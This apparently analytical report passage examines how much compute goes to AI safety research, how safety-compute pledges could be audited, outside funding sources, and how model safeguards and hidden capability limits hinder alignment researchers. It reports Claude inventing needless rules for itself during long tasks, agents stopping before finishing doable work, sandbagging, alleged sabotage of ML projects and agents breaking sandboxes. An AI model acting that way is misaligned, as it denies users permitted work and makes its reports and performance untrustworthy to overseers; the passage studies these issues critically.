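The 12 percent figure is relevant to whether agents will help alignment more than capabilities. In that week, safety's share of AI-run research was about twice its share of all research compute. But this doesn't show that agents are better at safety work. Capabilities research includes large training runs, which can use enormous amounts of compute with few agents, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

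Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". But the percentage was a share of Anthropic's research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work.

If a company doesn't publish the share of its compute that goes to safety, an outsider might instead count what fraction of its papers concern safety. This count is easy to do and repeat, but it measures only what the company chooses to publish, so a company that grew more secretive about capabilities would appear to care more about safety. For example, if a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes all of the safety work but only 10 of the capabilities projects, half its papers are about safety although only a tenth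 of its projects are.

It is also hard to tell from a paper how much compute the research used. A study that used little compute on a small model counts the same as one that used a lot on a frontier model. The Superalignment team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one in December 2023, while, by Kahn's account, OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for chips. Publication counts can show that a company has an active safety team, but they are a poor guide to how the company treats that team.

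### Why the share is hard to measure

Even a company that wanted to report honestly would have to make several choices that change the answer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular public reports on compute, mainly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in capabilities research. They illustrate the idea with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
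|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

Of the 21 percent of compute used to serve customers, 2 percentage points also contribute to training. "Other research" is work with minimal side benefits for capabilities, and for simplicity the following calculations treat all of it as safety research. Safety research then takes 4 percent of the company's total compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute (4 / 68). Two companies doing identical safety work could therefore publish different numbers if one pledged a share of its "computing resources" and the other pledged a share of its "research compute."

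Counting product safeguards as safety research can raise the figure further. A company has to run safeguard classifiers whether or not it does any alignment research, but if the invented company included them, the safety share of its research compute would rise from 6 to 11 percent. Counting the monitoring of a company's own agents can also raise the figure. This monitoring may prevent harm, but it doesn't by itself produce new knowledge about how to align the next model.

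Work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as RLHF, is the hardest to classify. Reviewers might disagree about whether training a model to write more reliable code counts as alignment or capabilities. If the invented company relabeled a tenth of its capabilities research as safety, the safety share of its research compute would rise from 6 to 15 percent with no change in the research itself.

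Anthropic's rule against padding the safety share differs from Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic assigned compute to capabilities if it served both aims equally, so work that mainly serves safety could presumably still count as safety. Dean and Larsen would count any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. Their rule protects better against padding, but a company that pledged a share of its compute under it would have a reason to avoid some useful alignment work, such as RLHF, which would have earned no credit.

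Shared training runs raise a similar problem. In the August trial on Claude Opus 4.8, an agent trained an early checkpoint of a model that Anthropic was building anyway. The safety researchers could not have done the experiment without the original training run, which must have used far more compute than the experiment. A company could count none of that run as safety compute, or a proportion of it. Counting only the extra compute seems most sensible because it measures what the company gave up for safety, though it also makes safety research look small compared with the training runs it depends on.

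### The case for a fixed share and the case against

The best argument for a fixed share comes from what happened at OpenAI. A safety team that has to argue for its compute every quarter competes with projects that have launch dates and paying customers, while the benefits of its own work may not appear for years. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. A fixed share would have protected the team's compute even without him.

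The argument is stronger once AI agents do most of the research, because a company that wants alignment research to keep pace with capabilities research then has to control how it divides compute between the two. Splitting compute equally would not guarantee that both advance at the same rate.

One argument against giving safety research more compute is that compute may not be what it lacks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a researcher trying to work out what would make a test for deception convincing may need a good idea more than additional chips.

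A rough estimate suggests that both sides can be right. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, uses 68 percent of them for research, and gives 6 percent of that to safety. Its safety researchers would have about 41,000 chips running around the clock. At $3 per chip-hour, that is worth about $20 million a week, enough to repeat Anthropic's April experiment on small models more than a thousand times. That would produce more results than a team of 25 could read, let alone check. But the same sum would pay for only about 14 to 54 runs on a model 100 times larger. Compute could therefore be plentiful for work on small models and scarce for work on frontier models, and the overall share given to safety would not show whether researchers have enough for the work they want to do.

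A compute target can also encourage waste. Every hour of compute that the April agents wasted on bad ideas would have counted towards a quota. A team that had to use 20 percent of compute by the end of a quarter might run one enormous experiment when it would have learned more from ten small ones. Dean and Larsen have a related worry, that a company could improve its reported numbers without improving what they are supposed to measure, even if nobody intends to deceive.

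In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" and for constant testing of models in development. This suggests another objection to a separate safety budget, which makes less sense if safety work happens mostly inside the teams that build the models. Their view is reasonable for making current products safe. It fits research on superintelligence less well, because that research concerns systems nobody has built yet, so no product team is responsible for it.

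Some proposals would have companies change how they divide compute in response to specific events. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests defining in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff out of the risky research. The company could use them to make automated research safer or society more resilient, but also to serve customers and develop new applications. The plan could therefore slow dangerous work without adding anything to alignment research.

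*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes tying the minimum share of compute that companies spend on safety to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing models. The post puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 169 points and asks for 25 percent by 205 points, with a larger share later. It bases the 25 percent on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The comparison is weak because the cost of containment buildings doesn't show how much compute alignment researchers could use well. Tying the commitment to a capability score is more useful than the 25 percent figure, because companies may accept a future obligation more readily than an immediate one.

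Many of the objections to giving safety research a fixed share of compute are objections to forcing teams to spend it. A company could instead reserve a share that its safety researchers may use without further approval, and return whatever they leave unused to other work. The researchers would have no reason to waste compute, and leadership could not refuse their requests until the reserve ran out. If the researchers regularly left half of the reserve unused, that would be evidence that a shortage of people or ideas limited their work more than a shortage of compute.

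### What a checkable pledge must state

A company's pledge to spend a percentage of its compute on safety can be checked only if it states the base, the period, what counts as safety work and who will audit it. The base, meaning the total from which the percentage is taken, could be all compute or only research compute, and it could be fixed on one date or grow with the company. The company also has to say how it adds up different chips, because otherwise it could meet the pledge with old hardware. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert everything into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion rates.

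A commitment to spend compute on safety has to be measured over periods short enough for someone to notice a failure. OpenAI's promise covered four years and set no interim amounts, so the company could dissolve the Superalignment team in the first year without clearly breaking it. Dean and Larsen suggest reporting every two weeks. Quarterly reports may be more sensible for the share of compute spent on safety, because a single large training run would distort the figure for a shorter period.

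A definition needs rules for disputed cases, including dual-use research, shared training runs and product safeguards, but no rule will settle all of them. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, chosen at random with more weight given to projects that use more compute. If a company had mislabeled a tenth of the compute in that category, the chance that a sample of 30 would miss all of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If it had mislabeled only 2 percent, the sample would miss it more than half the time. The sample is therefore likely to expose large-scale mislabeling, provided the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise it.

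Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the company gives auditors records to check by logging who ran each job, when, and on what kind of chip. For research jobs, the log also includes the code, the data, and any agent that started the job. They single out two ways a company could evade the audit: running capabilities research on computers outside its own records, and labeling that research as something else. They want misreporting to carry legal penalties, partly because a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to investigate it before reporting it.

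They think the basic version of this scheme would not withstand a determined company, but that stronger measures could keep the error around 6 percent. That would be precise enough to confirm the slowdown in their example, in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, but it may not be precise enough for a safety pledge. If they mean 6 percentage points of total compute, the possible error is larger than the entire share of compute that the invented company uses for other research. An auditor checking a safety pledge would have to directly examine the jobs labeled as safety, not just the totals.

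No outside auditor checks Anthropic's published share, although the company plans to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it, monitor measures of this kind. OpenAI's pledge omitted much more of what would be needed to check it. A checkable pledge could have said, for example, that in every quarter until June 2027, at least 20 percent of the capacity OpenAI had running on 5 July 2023, adjusted for chip speed, would go to research on aligning systems smarter than people, and that an outside auditor would publish the amount. Even that pledge would have covered less than 1 percent of OpenAI's total compute by mid-2026 if the total tripled each year.

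## Compute for safety researchers outside the companies

University and non-profit groups have no say in how an AI company divides its chips, so they depend on donors and governments for compute. Cash grants are the most flexible support because they can pay for chips, tokens or salaries. Cloud credits are prepaid use of one provider's machines or models, and donated cluster time is a block of hours on a particular group of computers. Companies also take on outside researchers as fellows and pay for their experiments, and some governments run research clouds that scientists can apply to use. An automated experiment needs both chips and tokens, so a group with free hours on a supercomputer still has to buy tokens or run its agents on an open-weight model.

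### Grants, credits and fellowships

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 for researchers anywhere in the world, is one of the largest funds for outside work. The first round is worth over £27 million for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average is about £450,000. The UK government also promised up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Split equally among 60 projects, the credits would come to about £83,000 each, enough for roughly six experiments like Anthropic's $18,000 one.

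According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the institute pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional cases. A non-profit without reserves could therefore struggle to pay for a large experiment in its first month unless credits covered it.

The first round was also slow. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the grants almost seven months later, on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The department promised a second round for that summer. But by August, the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

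Members of the team that ran the fund have since founded Resolution, a research organisation that plans to automate much of its alignment work. Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder, awarded it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution will buy tokens for theoretical work and chips for small and medium experiments, but it rules out large training runs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says this is the funder's largest AI safety grant and that it is encouraging other grantees to consider larger compute budgets.

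The largest donation of compute is from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which announced it on 14 October 2026 (CNA, *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*). Nvidia will pay for $50 million of computing a year for five years, through cloud companies based in the UK. Part of it will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Most of it is for other UK researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. This field includes robotics and secure test environments as well as alignment, so alignment researchers will have to compete for the computing. Nvidia has yet to agree on the cloud providers and commercial terms. It also hasn't explained how it calculated the dollar value, which matters because cloud companies charge very different prices for the same chip.

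AI companies' programmes are smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Researchers can spend the credits only on Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning such models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits. That would pay for the agents in a single sycophancy run at the rate in Anthropic's August study, $4 per agent-hour.

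Fellowships can be worth more. Anthropic's call for 2026 fellows offered about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over four months, in addition to a stipend. Fellows may also get to use internal models, as in the trial on the early Opus checkpoint. For groups that want to stay independent, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for people who will work there in person.

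### Public research clouds

Publicly funded computing clusters can offer more compute, but safety researchers share them with the rest of science. The UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion in computing, including the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Medical researchers and climate scientists can apply to use them too.

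The US equivalent is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024, in which federal agencies contribute supercomputer time and companies contribute credits. Nvidia pledged $30 million to the pilot, and OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for work on safety and the social effects of AI. Researchers at US institutions submit proposals to use these resources. In 2025 the NSF began looking for an organisation to run a long-term version.

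CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still a plan. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical fields to design it. Their report is due by 1 January 2027 and must propose how to choose users and projects. Under the law, even this planning will only go ahead if the legislature funds it, and the law doesn't pay for any chips.

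### Who chooses the recipients

Many donors make the models that alignment researchers study or profit from their success.

| Source of compute | Who chooses recipients | Donors' interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Not announced | Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and some of the research will use its own security software |
| Alignment Project | A panel, with funders allowed to score applications too | Funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS |
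| Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving | Its main donors put money into Anthropic |
| Thinking Machines Lab credits | The company | It makes open-weight models and sells the service on which researchers spend the credits |
| Company fellowships | The company | It develops the models |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | The NSF and its partners | AI and chip companies donate part of the resources |
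| CalCompute | Not yet decided | Not yet known |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. The company says in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that its money only increases the number of projects the fund can support and does not influence how it selects them. The timing partly supports this, because OpenAI announced the gift a day before the first grants. But the fund's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a donor could have some influence if it wanted to. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists an OpenAI board member, Zico Kolter, among the fund's advisers.

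None of this shows that a donor has blocked a project. The conflict also matters more when the findings could hurt the donor's business. OpenAI loses nothing if a grantee finds a better way to train sycophancy out of small models, but it could lose customers if a grantee showed that its newest model deceives them. A group planning the second kind of study would be safer with cash from several sources than with credits from the company whose model it was testing.

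Philanthropic money is further removed from the companies but still has ties to them. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple moved the stake to a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest, and it was worth an estimated $500 million that November. They can no longer profit from it personally, but the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's value. They own no stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

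More of this money may soon come from Anthropic shares. The company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* estimates that the cofounders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity is worth $112 billion. If a thousandth of that went to compute for safety research, it would exceed two years of Nvidia's donation. The cofounders have not said how much will go to AI safety, and many employees who might also give cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

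### What $50 million a year buys

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Nvidia's donation is about 0.1 percent of that:

$50 million / $40 billion = 0.00125

Anthropic spends as much as the donation in about 11 hours. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and if that continues, the donation will equal 0.03 percent of its annual spending a year from now.

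Much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so comparing the donation with the company's spending on safety is fairer. If half of its compute spending went to research and 6 percent of that half went to safety (the share Anthropic reported for one week in July), its safety researchers would use $1.2 billion of compute a year, 24 times Nvidia's annual donation.

For small experiments, though, $50 million is a lot of money. It would pay for about 2,800 repeats of the $18,000 experiment every year, or more than 50 a week. Spending 40 hours reviewing each one would take about 60 full-time people, and Nvidia's pledge doesn't include salaries.

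The donation also pays for chips rather than for another company's tokens. At $3 per chip-hour, $50 million rents about 1,900 chips around the clock for a year. That would cover the training for about 220,000 August-style runs, but the Claude agents for that many runs would cost more than $200 million. Recipients will therefore have a strong reason to use part of the donated compute to run open-weight models as their agents, even if those agents are weaker researchers.

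The same money would pay for far fewer runs on large models. At the costs estimated earlier for a 400-billion-parameter model, $50 million would pay for the experiments in 35 to 140 runs a year. If 60 groups shared it equally, each could afford at most two runs a year.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers without access to the internals of a company's models can learn a good deal from open-weight models. They can read a model's internal activity while it answers, retrain it, and remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. They can also keep the same version for years so that others can repeat the work, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any time.

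Researchers need this kind of access to answer some safety questions. Thinking Machines Lab suggests testing whether a model's safeguards survive later fine-tuning, and when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely. Fine-tuning can also show whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but doesn't display it. A model might fail a chemistry test because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse. If it passes after a little fine-tuning, it probably had the knowledge already.

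Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Benchmarks may also understate the gap if developers tune their models to do well on public tests.

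However, few outside groups can afford to retrain the models that are only four months behind. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes six chips. Full training usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter, to keep track of the corrections as well as the parameters, which brings the minimum to 46 chips. Methods that train only a small number of added parameters need far fewer chips, but they change the model less thoroughly. Many groups instead work with models of a few billion parameters, which are much further from the frontier.

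Researchers can't learn how a particular closed model behaves by testing an open-weight model, even a large one. Whether Claude hides its mistakes, for example, depends on how Anthropic trained it. Outsiders also can't use an open-weight model to find out whether a training method works in a company's production system, how well the company's monitoring catches misbehavior by its agents, or what those agents do in internal deployment. Most open releases include only the finished model, without the checkpoints and training data researchers need to trace when a fault first appeared or what caused it. A few fully open projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, publish both, but their models are well behind the frontier.

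The lag matters most for faults that appear only in the most capable models. If a group waited four months for an open-weight model with such a fault, then applied to a fund as slow as the Alignment Project, it would start work almost a year after the fault first appeared.

OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it announced its gift. It said research that depends on frontier models and significant compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore", and that it wanted to support conceptual work that people can do elsewhere. This division of labour makes sense for theory, which is cheap and benefits from people with different assumptions. It works less well for finding faults in frontier models, because it leaves that research mostly to the companies that sell them.

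## When model restrictions block safety research

An outside researcher who can pay for a frontier model may still be unable to use it for safety research. Companies screen requests to their strongest models and reserve some versions for vetted customers. They designed these restrictions mainly to stop hackers, bioweapon makers and rival developers, but alignment researchers make many of the same requests.

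### How a safeguard classifier handles a request

A safeguard classifier scores how likely each incoming request is to be dangerous. If the score is above a threshold the company has set, the company's software either refuses the request or sends it to a weaker model. Otherwise, the main model answers. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent work.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used safety classifiers that favored wide coverage over precision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that this allowed the company to launch sooner. The classifiers sometimes blocked harmless messages. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher, told Mint that he couldn't even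 say "hello" to Fable. He suspected that the biology in his chat history was the cause. According to The Decoder, more than 95 percent of sessions did not trigger the classifiers.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus and the user sees a notice. Research agents usually call the model through the API, where flagged requests are refused by default, with a category for the reason. Developers can choose to have these requests automatically rerouted to a weaker model instead.

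Refusals and rerouting can both spoil an automated experiment. A refusal may halt an agent partway through a 48-hour run. Rerouting keeps the agent running but switches it to another model, so a study of how well Fable does alignment work would partly measure Opus. The API records each switch, so a team can discard the affected runs, but the team has already paid for them.

### Why alignment research looks like misuse

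A classifier judges a request by its text, which often doesn't reveal the sender's purpose because a safety researcher and a saboteur could send identical requests. For example, a researcher testing a program that monitors AI agents needs examples of agents hiding sabotage in code. A researcher testing a way to remove deception from models needs a deceptive model to try it on, and may ask an agent to write training data that teaches a model to lie.

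Fable also had a classifier for work on frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were designing AI chips, building the systems that spread training over many chips, and building pipelines for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Some safety research needs the same systems and pipelines, though making a small model less sycophantic is not on the list. A researcher studying whether a fault begins in pretraining needs a pretraining pipeline, and an alignment method for a large model has to run on the same systems as the rest of the model's training.

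The classifier has caught some similar work. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's API documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category.

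Most flagged requests can be innocent even if the classifier is rarely wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers send one million requests and only 100 are the kind the company wants to stop. The classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false flags = 0.0004 × 999,900 ≈ 400

innocent share of all flags = 400 / (90 + 400) ≈ 82 percent

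The classifier flags about 490 requests, 0.05 percent of the traffic, and four in five are innocent. Most flags are false because innocent requests outnumber the others by about 10,000 to one. Even if the company cut the error rate to 0.01 percent, 100 of the 190 flags would still be false.

Alignment researchers would get more than their share of these errors. Suppose they send 2,000 of the million requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of those because of their subject. They would then receive 100 of the 400 false flags, though they sent only 0.2 percent of the requests.

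Longer runs are more likely to be flagged. If flags are independent, an agent that sends 100 requests at the 5 percent rate has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing without one. Even at the average rate of 0.04 percent, an agent that sends 1,000 requests has about a one in three chance of at least one flag.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On page 13 of the original system card, the company wrote that it would make Fable less effective at requests aimed at frontier model development, rather than refuse them or reroute them to Opus. This safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

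Anthropic named three possible methods: altering the prompt before the model received it, adding a pattern to the network's internal activity to push the model's behaviour in some direction (a steering vector), or training a small number of extra parameters. The original text, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated the effect at about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

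The effect on those organisations would not have been negligible. If each sent an average number of requests, the limits would have applied to roughly 30 percent of their traffic (0.03 / 0.1). They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the percentage.

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called the policy "appalling" and wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told Mint that the guardrail had met with "uniform disdain" and a lot of justified anger.

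Some critics had interests of their own. Ball announced later that month that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Will Brown, who complained that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research, leads research at Prime Intellect, an AI startup. But the most important objection for safety research is that a hidden limit can corrupt an experiment, and that holds regardless of who raises it.

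A researcher measuring Fable's skill at AI development could have tested a weakened version without knowing it. Alignment researchers also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If Fable did poor work, an outsider could not have told whether it was sandbagging, had reached the limit of its ability, or had been weakened by Anthropic. The limits probably had little direct effect on studies of small models, since Anthropic was targeting large-scale development, but nobody outside the company could check where the limits applied.

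Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company told Wired. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had disclosed the original policy, but users had no way of knowing when it applied. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly claimed that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction.

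The visible policy also has a drawback. The commenter who was moved to Opus noted that the change brought a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. More researchers might lose access to Fable for some requests than under the hidden policy. The visible policy is still better for experiments, because a team can exclude interruptions it knows about.

### The complaints of November 2026

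In late November, developers again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects. One of them, who builds image models for pixel art, posted broken images from a model that Claude had helped him build. Beside them he posted clean images from a model that was built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and had a sixth as much training. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work.

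Arbus, an Anthropic executive, confirmed that the company had used hidden limits for the first two days after Fable 5's launch, but said that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed some of the complaints on "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and sometimes keeps following them when they no longer help. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), the company had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Anthropic was working on a fix and, in the meantime, advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

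Anthropic's test results make a reliability problem plausible. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released the same month. On open-ended research tasks, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, 6 to 13 percent of medium- and high-difficulty sessions ended with the model leaving work unfinished that it could have done, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software around the agent reduced early stops.

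An agent that gives up before running the experiment is a poor alignment researcher, whatever the cause. But Anthropic's own tests show only that Claude sometimes stops early, and they can't establish why a particular user's project failed. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement for faster technological progress, asked Anthropic for outside audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. Arbus asked users for session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate. This would help individual users, but Anthropic would still be investigating itself.

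Anthropic had also started limiting some abilities during training. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company held back gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language-model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 performed about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas and that the change had not affected related abilities such as writing software with agents.

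Anthropic disclosed this limit, unlike a limit that switches on for particular requests without notice. But it is part of the model, so users get no warning when it affects their work and can't remove it by rewording a request. A researcher whose agent writes a slow training program may be seeing an ordinary mistake, overcaution, or a limit that Anthropic added on purpose. As evidence against a deliberate limit, Anthropic says that overcaution also appears in Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training changes.

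### Who gets the less restricted models

Companies also restrict a model by choosing who may use it. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to ITPro, it judged the model too capable at hacking for general release and gave it to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Many of the partners joined through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software.

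Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos, in collaboration with the US government. TechSpot reported that by September Anthropic was also giving access to approved life-sciences organisations. Organisations can now apply through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

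OpenAI set a similar restriction within a single model, GPT-6 Astra. At its release in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions.

Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. He said this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. Officials were worried about hacking, the same concern that had led them to block Fable's deployment earlier that month. Hashim called the process ad hoc and criticised its lack of defined standards, but he thought it good that the government was acting at all.

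This kind of access can also end suddenly. The National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to the model during the dispute between Anthropic and the White House. An academic group would have had even less influence over the decision, and losing access would have stopped any study that depended on the model.

Alignment researchers have no obvious way into these programmes. A group that studies how AI agents attack computer systems might qualify as a cybersecurity organisation, and one that studies biological misuse might qualify under life sciences. Neither programme is designed for someone who wants to train a deceptive model or find out how misalignment begins in pretraining. Admission to Mythos might not help, because Anthropic relaxes its safeguards mainly for biology and cybersecurity. The AI-development skills that the company limited in training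 would also stay limited for vetted users, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one model.

Researchers can instead join the company temporarily as fellows and may get to use its internal models. A few outside organisations also test models before release, under agreements with the developers. Everyone else can use the public model and accept the interruptions, or switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind.

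In early testing of its public models, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. This should help researchers who test jailbreaks or study attacks by agents, but the figures are little guide to whether blocks on AI development have also fallen.

### The companies' reasons and the best tool

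Companies give three main reasons for the restrictions, the most familiar of which is misuse. Fortune (2026) described the fear that unrestricted access to a model as capable as Mythos would make it easier to carry out cyberattacks or develop bioweapons. This is a strong reason to filter those subjects. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm.

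Developers also restrict their models to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and produces copies with Claude's abilities but without its safeguards. It also says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent.

One of Anthropic's defences against copying may hinder safety research. The company now prevents API users from editing Claude's earlier context, because distillers used such edits to try to extract its reasoning. Safety researchers make similar edits to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They change a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If the defence blocks those edits, outside researchers will have to run the test on other models.

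Anthropic's remaining reason is that AI systems are starting to speed up their own development. Futurism notes that, days before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic published a report on AI that builds itself. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it worries about accelerating other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, but remains uncertain how severe the risk is.

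Critics reply that Anthropic keeps the best tool for AI research for itself. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* contains evidence for this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR also estimated that research inside Anthropic goes about 1.9 times as fast with a newer model that the company had not released. If alignment research speeds up by a similar amount, alignment researchers at Anthropic have a large advantage over those outside.

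thezvi had defended the June restrictions on the ground that customers lost nothing. Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos, he argued, so the alternative to Fable with filters was Opus all the time. He estimated that the filters fired on something like 5 percent of ordinary queries, and Fable was better than Opus for the rest. This is a good answer to a customer who feels cheated. It doesn't answer the researcher who is worried that the company's employees can investigate a fault with better tools than any independent critic.

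The filter serves both Anthropic's safety goals and its commercial interest, so the filter alone isn't evidence of which mattered more. How the company treats alignment researchers would be better evidence, because exempting them makes sense if the only goal is to slow dangerous development but has little point if the only goal is to protect its lead. An exemption would carry some risk, because methods such as RLHF also make models more useful, and a rival could describe its product work as alignment. Anthropic faced the same problem in biology, where research can cure or cause disease, and responded by vetting researchers.

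### The safe harbour proposal

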